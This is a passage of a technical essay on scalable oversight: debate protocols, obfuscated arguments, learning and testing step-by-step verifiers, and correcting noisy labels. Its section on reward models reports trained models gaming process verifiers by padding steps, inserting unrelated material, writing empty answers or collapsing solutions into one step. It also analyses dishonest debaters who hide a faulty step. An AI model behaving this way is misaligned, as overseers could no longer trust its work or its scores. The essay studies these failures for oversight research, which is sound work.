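Training debaters only to win can also fail, even when the judge makes no mistakes. A proposer with the right answer and the right argument wins every round, so in the worst case an opponent loses every round whatever it does. If opponents are judged by their worst case, one that always gives in is as good as any other. In an example with four combinations of answer and argument, a proposer facing such an opponent starts with the wrong answer and a useless argument a quarter of the time. In those cases, it still wins every round and never corrects itself. If the score counts only the rounds that the opponent could have won, the opponent has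 to contest wrong answers, and the average number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

### Faults that the critic cannot find

So far, the critic has been able to check each step itself. It may not be able to when the steps are too large to judge directly and the debaters have to break them into smaller claims. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the resulting problem, called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest writer can quickly produce an argument that an honest critic would need an impossibly long time to refute.

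For example, let N be the product of two different 300-digit primes, and suppose the writer claims that N is prime. The argument divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 20 ranges, and each of its 20 steps states that one range contains no factor of N. Exactly one step is false. The critic can use a fast test to show that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no known method would find one in a reasonable time. The critic therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't tell which step is false. In this case the critic could show the overseer the test instead, but few subjects have such a test.

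An overseer can't distrust all arguments of this form, because all 20 steps would be true for a prime number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore has the critic estimate the probability that each step is true, instead of naming a faulty step. For N, the critic could give each range 95 percent. The writer then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If the writer can't find the factor either, it has no good way to choose.

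The paper proves that an honest critic can win on average with about as much computation as its dishonest opponent, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest writer can always win if it can break the problem into parts that it can solve, and if the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't change the conclusion much. The writer needs only one stable argument, but the argument about ranges is not stable even for a true prime, because small doubts about each of its 20 necessary steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

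*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies stability exactly. In its debate, the writer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the writer loses, or pick one subclaim at random and continue with it. After d levels of debate, a human judges the last subclaim.

Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ (rho), is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. The critic picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight in that smallest sum. If the conclusion is false, the writer must have lied about at least one set whose reversal changes the conclusion, so the critic picks a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

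Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the writer lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so a random pick has a chance of about 26 percent or more of finding a lie, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If the writer lists only 50 papers, one lie is enough to change the result, and ρ is 50. For a proof with 20 necessary steps, ρ is 20. A critic that can't find the faulty step would need 59 random picks for a 95 percent chance of hitting it, so the overseer would do better to judge all 20 steps.

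With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. It takes 191 debates, each with one human judgement, to catch it with 95 percent confidence. Checking every subclaim would take 99³ judgements, or almost a million.

These counts assume a perfect overseer. If the overseer misjudges a random 5 percent of the final subclaims, an honest writer loses 5 percent of debates, while a dishonest one may lose only 6.4 percent. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,900 debates, by the usual approximation for comparing two proportions. The developer also has to know the overseer's error rate to within about one percentage point.

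Li and colleagues also prove that any reliable method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, which makes their protocol optimal for each individual problem. This limit counts the critic's predictions of human judgements as well as the actual judgements. A critic that could predict the verdict on almost a million subclaims could therefore still use the 2023 method to reduce the human work to one judgement. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

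*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols that need only one model instead of two if the calculation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, wherever they occur. A single 20-step proof is not robust because one wrong verdict changes the result. If there were five independent 20-step proofs and only three had to hold, the result would survive any two wrong verdicts out of 100. The paper suggests that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, but it leaves open which realistic tasks qualify and whether its protocols are efficient in practice.

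### An experiment with weak judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple form of debate with language models in every role. A strong model answered programming problems or grid puzzles, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its answer without a critic.

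The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often judges worked through the problem themselves when they reached a correct verdict, according to a review of transcripts.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
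|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at nearly the same rate.

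Elasky and colleagues suggest that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check its objection instead of just repeating it. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not improve. With only five pairs, this hypothesis is plausible but not established. Further rounds of argument brought no benefit beyond the critic's first statement, which is encouraging for cross-examination because that method uses only one objection. But the judges saw the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if they had seen only a single step.

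People may respond to a critic differently from weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges with weaker models, some of which had been given false beliefs, and found that debate helped only the humans correct themselves. Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were also more reliable, so a developer could send the less confident ones to a second overseer.

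## Verifiers that must hold when the model revises its answers

Suppose a verifier rejects a 20-step solution at step 7, and the model rewrites that step until the verifier accepts. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover the accepted solution because, as Balcan and colleagues point out, the verifier's feedback may have moved the model's output away from the distribution of solutions that people labelled.

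Many faulty steps pass simply because the model gets repeated attempts. If the model can't do step 7 and the verifier accepts a random 5 percent of faulty rewrites, the chance that a faulty one has passed is 64 percent after 20 attempts and 99 percent after 100. Even if the model repairs the step in one rewrite out of ten, 31 percent of the steps that finally pass are faulty.

In practice, a verifier's errors are rarely random, so it may accept one way of phrasing a fault every time. For example, the model could rewrite step 4 of the proof about 24 as "since 4 × 6 = 24, any multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24", which contains a true equation and the same false rule. If such rewrites make up 1 percent of the labelled distribution, a verifier can accept all of them and still meet a target of ε = 0.05. A model that keeps rewriting the step will eventually produce one.

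### When the verifier's score becomes the reward

Training a model to get high scores from a verifier applies the same pressure over a whole training run. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from process reward models. The trained models earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1 but solved fewer than 4 percent of the problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learned to add unrelated solved material to their solutions, and then earned perfect rewards while answering almost none of the test problems correctly.

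The models in *ScalePRM* also changed the size of their steps. When the reward depended partly on the share of valid steps, they split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with one faulty step out of 20 is 95 percent valid, and adding 80 trivial valid steps raises this to 99 percent. When the reward shrank with the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into a single step. Rejecting a solution for any faulty step removes the reward for padding, but the verifier still has a much harder judgement to make when the whole solution is one step.

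Changing the labels used to train a verifier can change how a model exploits it without stopping the exploitation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a model trained against a verifier that had learned from ground-truth step labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly. A model trained against a verifier that had learned without such labels wrote one long step and stopped. The researchers then trained the first kind of verifier on labels produced by the second. The empty answers disappeared, but the model again ended up writing a single long step.

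### A guarantee for every solution to a problem

Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger goal, which they call trustable verification. Only the problems have to come from a fixed distribution. On all but a share ε of new problems, the verifier must accept the correct solutions and reject every faulty one, however the model produced it.

Suppose that each problem has only a few correct solutions, that the training set contains all of them, and that the set of possible steps is finite.

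1. Arrange the correct solutions to a problem as a tree, so that solutions with the same beginning share a branch.
2. At each point in the tree, take every possible next step that the tree doesn't contain. Label the partial solution that ends with this step as faulty.
3. Every faulty solution leaves the tree at some step. To accept the solution, a verifier would have to say yes at that step, which contradicts a label.
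4. A verifier that is wrong about any solution to a training problem therefore disagrees with at least one label for that problem.
5. The elimination argument now works with problems in place of solutions, and gives m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

In the running example this number is again 13,900, but it now counts problems with complete lists of correct solutions. Nobody has to judge the deviations, because the list determines their labels. The version for infinite classes replaces log T with the logarithm of T times the number of possible steps times the number of correct solutions. Steps of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸⁰ possible steps, so with one correct solution the logarithm rises from about 3 to 187.

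The difficulty is getting complete lists. One correct version of the proof about 24 uses consecutive even numbers, but one can also write n = 2j + 1 and show that n³ − n = 24 × (1² + 2² + … + j²). If the list contains only the first proof, the second counts as faulty from its first step, and so does a reworded version of the first. The assumption better fits an example from Balcan and colleagues, a solver that follows a fixed rule and so produces one solution per problem.

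A verifier this strict can also solve problems. If each problem has one correct solution, a program can try every possible first step, keep the one the verifier accepts, and repeat this for each later step. With 1,000 possible steps and solutions of 20 steps, this takes at most 20,000 checks. Learning such a verifier is therefore about as hard as learning to write the solutions, at least when the number of possible steps is small.

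### One correct solution out of many

Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. Suppose the learner gets one random correct solution to each training problem and no faulty ones. The verifier must still reject every faulty solution to most problems, but it may now reject a share λ of the correct ones.

Balcan and colleagues' method keeps all verifiers in H that accept every training solution, and accepts a new solution only if all of these verifiers do. Since h* is one of them, the combined verifier never accepts a faulty solution to any problem. At first it rejects many correct ones too, because any surviving verifier can block a solution. Their proof gives

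m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (λε)

The number of correct solutions needed grows linearly with the size of the class, |H|, rather than with its logarithm. The surviving verifiers act together, so the union bound must cover every set of verifiers that might survive, and there are 2^|H| such sets. With λ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, a class of only 1,000 verifiers, each of which can be identified with 10 bits, requires 139,200 correct solutions.

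No method can avoid this for every class of verifiers. Suppose all the possible solutions to a single problem are split into 16 equal groups, and the class H contains 16 verifiers, each of which rejects a different group and accepts the other 15. One verifier is correct, so the faulty solutions are those in the group it rejects.

A correct training solution rules out only its own group as the faulty one. After four training solutions, at least 12 groups are still equally likely to be faulty. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least eight groups, at least four of which are still in doubt. It therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty solutions.

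The same argument shows that |H|/4 training solutions are too few for larger classes of this form. At b = 1,000, |H|/4 is 2⁹⁹⁸, a number with 301 digits. The construction requires at least as many possible solutions as verifiers. This is easy to satisfy, since solutions with 20 steps need only 2⁵⁰ possibilities per step, and eight characters of plain text provide more than that.

This result holds for the worst class and depends on the lack of faulty examples. In the example with 16 groups, one solution labelled as faulty would be enough to identify the right verifier.

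### Learning a list of permitted rules

The lower bound does not apply to some classes, even without faulty examples. Suppose there are n possible rules of inference, or axioms, and a solution is correct if it uses only rules from an unknown list. H contains one verifier for each possible list, 2ⁿ in all. The method above accepts exactly those rules that have appeared in a correct training solution.

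H is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in H. For example, if each verifier is a list of permitted rules, combining two of them gives the list of rules they share. Because the combined verifier is in H, the ordinary elimination argument applies to it, with λε as the error target. Balcan and colleagues conclude that the number of solutions needed is of order n instead of 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the elimination formula gives 139,200, although H now contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers instead of 1,000. The class with 16 groups is not intersection-closed, because combining two different members gives a verifier that rejects two groups, and no member rejects two.

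The rules must be precise enough that some list of them is correct. The correct proof about 24 concludes that a number divisible by both 8 and 3 is divisible by 24. If the learner records this as "a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product", it will also accept the false step 4. The rule needs the condition that the two numbers share no factor other than 1. Adding such conditions increases the number of possible rules, and therefore n.

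### What one mislabelled solution does

The guarantee that the verifier never accepts a faulty solution depends on h* accepting every solution in the training set. If an overseer labels one faulty solution correct, h* rejects it and is eliminated. The remaining verifiers may all accept the same fault, so the guarantee no longer holds. When the verifier is a list of allowed rules, a single mislabeled proof that uses a false rule adds that rule to the list, and the verifier then allows the rule in every later solution.

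To have a 95 percent chance that 139,200 training solutions contain no such mistake, overseers could pass at most about one faulty solution per 2.7 million. The errors that remained in FrontierMath after expert vetting suggest that people are far less accurate than this.

A simple fix is to permit a rule only after it has appeared in several solutions. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 rules are false and one training solution in 1,000 is faulty, each using one false rule at random. Permitting every rule that appears at least once then lets in about 120 false rules. Requiring five appearances lowers the expected number to below 0.01, though the verifier will reject more correct solutions that use rare rules. The fix fails if overseers regularly overlook the same false rule, because that rule will soon appear five times.

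A similar problem arises when the training set is supposed to list every correct solution but omits some, because h* then disagrees with the list. Balcan and colleagues extend their agnostic bound to this setting. With the same constants as before, the bound requires about 557,000 problems in the running example. They give no such bound for learning from one random correct solution.

### Learning while the model responds

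A verifier can also learn from the solutions that a model writes in response to its verdicts. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues study this online setting, where the verifier judges one solution at a time and an overseer then reveals the position of the first faulty step. The guarantee doesn't assume that solutions come from a distribution, so it limits the number of mistakes the verifier makes on any sequence of solutions, even one an adversary chooses.

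They count two kinds of mistake separately. A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake when it places the fault too early. A learner that takes a majority vote among all verifiers still consistent with the labels makes at most log₂|H| mistakes in total, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining verifiers. This limit is 1,000 in the running example, but all of those mistakes could be soundness mistakes. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can have to make up to |H| − 1 completeness mistakes.

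The class that produces this large number is nearly the same as the one with 16 groups. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is faulty, and H contains one verifier for each possibility. A learner that must never accept a faulty step has to reject every step it hasn't seen before, so it could wrongly reject 999 correct steps. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until an overseer corrects it. That correction identifies the faulty step, so the learner makes only one mistake.

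The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension measures this trade-off for any class. An adversary picks a step, waits for the learner's verdict and then declares the opposite to be true, which is allowed as long as some verifier in H agrees with all the answers so far. The dimension for a budget of k soundness mistakes is the largest total number of mistakes the adversary can force on a deterministic learner that stays within the budget. In the example, it is 999 for k = 0 and 1 for any larger k.

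Balcan and colleagues also describe a learner that achieves this number. At each step, it calculates how many more mistakes could follow if "yes" were wrong and how many if "no" were, then gives the verdict with the lower number. This calculation may be infeasible for large classes.

They also give an upper limit on the dimension of any finite class. The table shows this limit for the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers in the running example.

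| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 | about 5 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 9 | about 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 99 | about 39,000 |
| 999 or more | 1,000 |

Some classes can do far better. For example, with a list of 1,000 possible rules, a learner that permits only rules it has seen confirmed makes no soundness mistakes and at most 1,000 completeness mistakes.

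Allowing some soundness mistakes during training is reasonable because an overseer can catch them. But the theory again assumes that the overseer is always right, and Balcan and colleagues leave noisy human feedback as an open question. One wrong label can do lasting harm here too. In the example with 1,000 steps, if the overseer labels a valid step as faulty, the learner concludes that all the other steps are valid and accepts the faulty one from then on.

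### Turning a weak writer into a reliable one

A verifier that has learned in this way makes rewriting useful. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.5 when all earlier steps are right. It completes a correct 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model may try each step up to 12 times, the model succeeds at least 99.5 percent of the time.

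*Verify to Amplify* proves that a learned verifier can produce a similar gain. The combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". The verifier's soundness mistakes limit how often the system outputs a faulty solution, so if the verifier makes none, the system never outputs one. The system can also use several models, such as one for algebra and another for geometry, because only one of them needs a reasonable chance of being right at each step.

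This assumes that every correct partial solution can still be completed, but a valid step may make no progress. Adding "n³ − n is even" to the proof about 24 is harmless, but a model could keep adding such remarks until it runs out of steps. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step makes progress as well as whether it is valid, which is harder and probably leads to more labelling errors.

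Training also takes a lot of human work. For the class of 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the first stage of the procedure uses about 160,000 problems. The overseer judges every step the model proposes, which can be up to 240 per problem for one model that is right half of the time. Once the verifier is mostly accurate, the average is closer to 40, which would total 6.4 million judgements. Labelling every step for the fixed-distribution guarantee took 278,000 judgements. The constants in the proof are generous, so a real system might need far fewer, but the gap gives some idea of how much more labelling it takes to cover a model that reacts to the verifier.

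### Why labels collected beforehand can miss the fault

It would take fewer resources to record how the model behaves when a perfect overseer checks its steps, and to train the verifier on those records. This is behaviour cloning, or learning by imitating an expert. But a perfect overseer never rejects a valid step, so the records don't include what the model does after a wrongful rejection.

Balcan and colleagues construct a case where this gap matters. The model sometimes proposes one of n doubtful steps, a fixed share of which are faulty. Otherwise it proposes a step from a much larger set that contains only one faulty step. If the verifier rejects a valid step, the model starts proposing the faulty step from the larger set half the time.

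The m training records cover only a small part of the doubtful steps and very probably don't include the hidden one. If the verifier accepts doubtful steps that aren't in the records, it accepts some faulty ones. If it rejects them, it wrongly rejects valid ones, and the model responds with the hidden faulty step. The verifier could guard against this by rejecting unfamiliar steps from the larger set, but nearly all of those are valid.

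Such a verifier has a soundness error rate of at least order n/m unless it often rejects valid steps. Training a verifier on the model's reactions to the verifier's own verdicts can bring the rate down to order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, because the wrongful rejection then happens during training and exposes the hidden step, which gets a label.

The result shows that interaction can help, but when one third of the doubtful steps are faulty, the proven bounds for the two methods separate only once n is above about 8,000. It is also unclear how often real models respond to a wrongful rejection by proposing a fault they otherwise almost never produce.

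Interaction doesn't always require a person present. If a problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has a complete list of them, the list can supply the label for any step the model proposes. Trustable verification makes the same demanding assumption when it uses complete lists.

### Small errors over many steps

In the amplification procedure, the model keeps every step the verifier accepts. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this can magnify small errors. They study verifiers that score a partial solution by how well it is likely to turn out. The model picks each next step with a probability proportional to its own probability for that step times the score of the resulting partial solution. With exact scores, this produces good solutions in the right proportions.

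In one of their examples, every step is a, b or c with equal probability, and a solution is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the verifier overrates partial solutions that end in a by 10 percent and scores all others exactly. The model then never picks c, but it picks a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. For solutions of 20 steps, one would have to replace about 8 percent of the model's solutions to restore the right proportions. That share rises to 37 percent for 400 steps and 71 percent for 2,000. All the model's solutions in this example are correct, but the same drift does harm when a verifier overrates faulty steps.

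In another example, the score arrives one step late, so it reflects the previous step. It doesn't help the model choose a step, so the output is the same as without a verifier. But if the model can go back, the late score can still help by identifying a bad previous step.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, a method that sometimes erases the latest step, with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores and the model's own probabilities. They prove that for a broad class of scoring errors, the results don't get worse as solutions get longer. In experiments that included generating sequences of matching brackets and test cases for Python programs, VGB did better than simpler sampling methods on several measures of how close the output came to the right distribution.

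Backtracking corrects for inaccurate scores on partial solutions, but not for a high score on a complete but faulty solution, because the method then treats that solution as one it should produce.

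## Testing a finished verifier with a small trusted sample

Testing a finished verifier takes far fewer labels than the 13,900 needed to train one in the running example, because the test involves only one verifier and so requires no union bound over H. A verifier that errs on at least 5 percent of solutions agrees with n correct labels with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 59. A developer who draws 59 new solutions at random, labels them correctly and finds that the verifier agrees with every label can therefore be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 5 percent.

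If a test finds no errors, it takes about 3/ε labels to show with 95 percent confidence that the verifier's error rate is below ε, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. A target of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 labels.

Because the 59-solution test allows no errors, a verifier that errs on only 1 percent of solutions fails it 45 percent of the time. Testing on 181 solutions and allowing up to four errors gives the same guarantee, and that verifier then passes about 96 percent of the time. The developer has to choose the sample size and the pass mark before seeing any results.

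To show that a verifier accepts fewer than 5 percent of faulty solutions, the sample has to contain at least 59 faulty ones. If one solution in ten is faulty, finding 59 takes about 590 random solutions on average, and about 720 to be 95 percent sure of getting enough. Planting faults in correct solutions is quicker, but the result then covers only planted faults, which may be easier to spot than the ones the model makes.

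### When the test labels are wrong

Suppose each accept-or-reject label is wrong with probability η, independently of the verifier's mistakes. The label and the verifier disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate D is:

D = ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = ε + η − 2εη

Solving for the true error rate gives:

ε = (D − η)/(1 − 2η)

At η = 0.1, a perfect verifier disagrees with 10 percent of the labels, and a verifier with an error rate of 5 percent disagrees with 14 percent. If the developer knows only that η is between 6 and 14 percent, a disagreement rate of 14 percent is compatible with any verifier error rate from zero to 9.1 percent.

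Rogan and Gladen published the general form of this correction in 1978, for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of cases and p is the share the test flags. The sensitivity q₁ is the probability that the test flags a true case, and the specificity q₀ is the probability that it clears a non-case. In our setting, a "case" is a solution the verifier gets wrong, and a disagreement flags it. Setting both q₀ and q₁ to 1 − η gives the formula for ε.

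The correction can be very imprecise if q₀ and q₁ come from small samples. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true share could be zero or 9 percent. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 people known to be HIV-negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the corrected figure is often negative.

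A developer can measure η by giving experts as much time as they need to determine the correct labels for some solutions, then comparing those labels with the ordinary ones. Suppose the developer wants to know ε to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, when η is about 0.1 and ε is about 0.05.

1. A small mistake in η changes the calculated ε by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2η) times as much, in the opposite direction. Here the factor is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125.
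2. The developer therefore has to know η to within 2/1.125 = 1.78 points.
3. With k adjudicated solutions, the 95 percent margin for η is 1.96 × √(η(1 − η)/k).
4. Setting this equal to 0.0178 gives k of about 1,090, even if D is known exactly.

Experts could use their time better by checking the verifier directly than by measuring η, the error rate of the ordinary labels. Measuring a verifier error rate of 5 percent to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence takes 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 adjudicated solutions. By the same formulas, measuring η takes fewer adjudicated solutions only if η is lower than the verifier's error rate.

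Checking the verifier directly also avoids the assumption that labels and verifier err independently. Suppose the verifier errs on 5 percent of solutions, including 3 percent where it misses a kind of fault that the ordinary labellers always miss too. On all other solutions, the labels are wrong 10 percent of the time. The verifier and the labels then disagree on 11.3 percent of all solutions, and the labels are wrong on 12.7 percent. From these two rates, the formula estimates the verifier's error rate as −1.9 percent.

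### Adding many judgements from a model

A language model can judge thousands of solutions at little cost. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine these judgements with a few trusted labels without assuming that the model is accurate. The method, PPI, computes an estimate from the model's judgements, then uses the trusted labels to measure and subtract the estimate's bias.

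Suppose experts adjudicate 400 random solutions and find that the verifier got 20 wrong, or 5 percent. On the same 400, a model judge disagrees with the verifier 56 times, or 14 percent, so the judge's disagreement rate overstates the verifier's error rate by 9 points. On another 10,000 solutions, the judge disagrees with the verifier 15 percent of the time. PPI subtracts the 9 points and estimates an error rate of 6 percent.

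If the judge errs independently on 10 percent of solutions, the 95 percent margin for this estimate is about 3 points. The 400 expert labels alone give 5 percent with a margin of 2.1 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by giving the judge a weight λ that depends on how informative it is. The estimate is then the experts' 5 percent plus λ times the 1-point difference between the judge's two rates. Here the best λ is about 0.3, which gives 5.3 percent with a margin of 1.9 points. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains.

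With unlimited judgements and the best λ, the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. The table applies this to a verifier with a 5 percent error rate and a margin of 2 points, assuming the judge errs independently of the verifier.

| Error rate of the model judge | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 456 |
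| 20% | 412 |
| 10% | 341 |
| 5% | 252 |
| 1% | 82 |

A judge as accurate as the verifier saves less than half of the labels. This agrees with a theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) that no debiasing method can save more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A developer testing the best available verifier is therefore unlikely to find a judge that saves more than half of the labels.

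Recent work on chatbot comparisons also finds small savings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, a 2026 paper on filtering predictions, GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.18. A judge with that correlation could save at most about 3 percent of the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same number of human labels on the test itself. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, did better than the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to do so. Preferences are more subjective than the validity of a proof, so a judge may do better on mathematics.

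*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test uses a few human labels to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, then allows for the uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose the limit is 25 percent, and the developer has 100 human labels and 10,000 judgements from a judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of good answers. By the paper's formula, the model passes if its corrected failure rate is below about 18.8 percent. The cutoff would be about 17.9 percent with the human labels alone, and 24.1 percent if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Most of the possible gain from using the judge is lost because 100 labels are too few to measure its error rates precisely.

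PPI is the better correction when the trusted labels are a fresh random sample from the test data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that with yes-or-no labels the weighted version of PPI is as precise as any method can be. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the trusted sample and the test data. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid in that case, provided the judge's error rates don't change.

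Very small trusted samples are risky with either method. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the methods it compared became unstable below that number. That paper estimated several regression coefficients at once, which is harder than estimating one error rate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for planning how many trusted labels to collect.

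The judge can also help choose which solutions the experts see. In the example, it disagrees with the verifier on 14 percent of solutions, and the verifier is wrong on about 32 percent of those but only 0.6 percent of the rest. If the experts label equal numbers from the two groups and the developer weights the results by group size, the developer needs about 165 labels instead of 456, by the usual approximation. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, which assumes that the trusted labels are a random sample.

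However, this approximation is too optimistic for rare errors. Finding no errors among 82 solutions on which the judge and verifier agree is still consistent with errors on up to 3.1 percent of all solutions. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 260 labels from this group, which uses up most of the saving. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by automatic scores, and adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

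### The test, step by step

1. Draw the sample after training, at random from the solutions that the verifier will have to judge, with one solution per problem. If the sample exists earlier, some of it may get into the training data. Suppose the verifier has memorised the labels of 30 percent of the test solutions. An error rate of 7 percent on new solutions then looks like 4.9 percent.

2. Hide the verifier's verdicts from the labellers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model judge's verdict, which draws labellers towards it. If labellers go along with 40 percent of the mistakes they would otherwise have caught, an error rate of 5 percent looks like 3 percent. A verifier with that error rate then passes the 59-solution test 17 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

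3. Have an expert adjudicate every disagreement between the verifier and the label, without knowing which verdict came from the verifier. Otherwise, at η = 0.1, even a perfect verifier agrees with all 59 labels only 0.2 percent of the time. The expert should also check a random sample of the agreements. If errors are independent, a tenth of the verifier's mistakes are hidden there because the label is wrong too, and the share is larger if labellers and verifier tend to miss the same faults.

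4. Report false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the numbers of faulty and correct solutions tested. In the recommender audit, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly cancelled out, so its estimate of the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. Users also need both error rates to know how far to trust an acceptance. If both are 5 percent, the standard formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* give 0.6 percent faulty solutions among those accepted when a tenth of all solutions are faulty, but 32 percent when nine tenths are.

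5. Draw a fresh sample after every retraining. The old result concerns a different verifier, and the developer may have used the old errors to improve the new one, so a second test on the same solutions would be too easy. Fresh samples alone are not enough if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. With 20 versions that each err on 5 percent of solutions, the chance that at least one passes a 59-solution test is 63 percent. Using 117 solutions for each test keeps this chance below 5 percent.

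A model judge also needs to be re-measured when the system it judges changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that provides no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for both could make the better model appear clearly worse.

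### Failures that a passed test can miss

A random sample of 3,000 solutions has about a 74 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in one solution out of 10,000. Even if the error rate is below 0.1 percent, a verifier that judges a million solutions may give up to 1,000 wrong verdicts. AISI raises the same problem for training methods whose guarantees hold only on average, because in some settings a single error could cause large-scale harm. It asks whether developers could limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. For a verifier, this could mean requiring a human check before anyone acts on a verdict with serious consequences.

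The experts who adjudicate may also miss the same kind of error as the labellers and the verifier, and then the test will show no errors of that kind, however large the sample. Planted faults would expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to include that kind of error.

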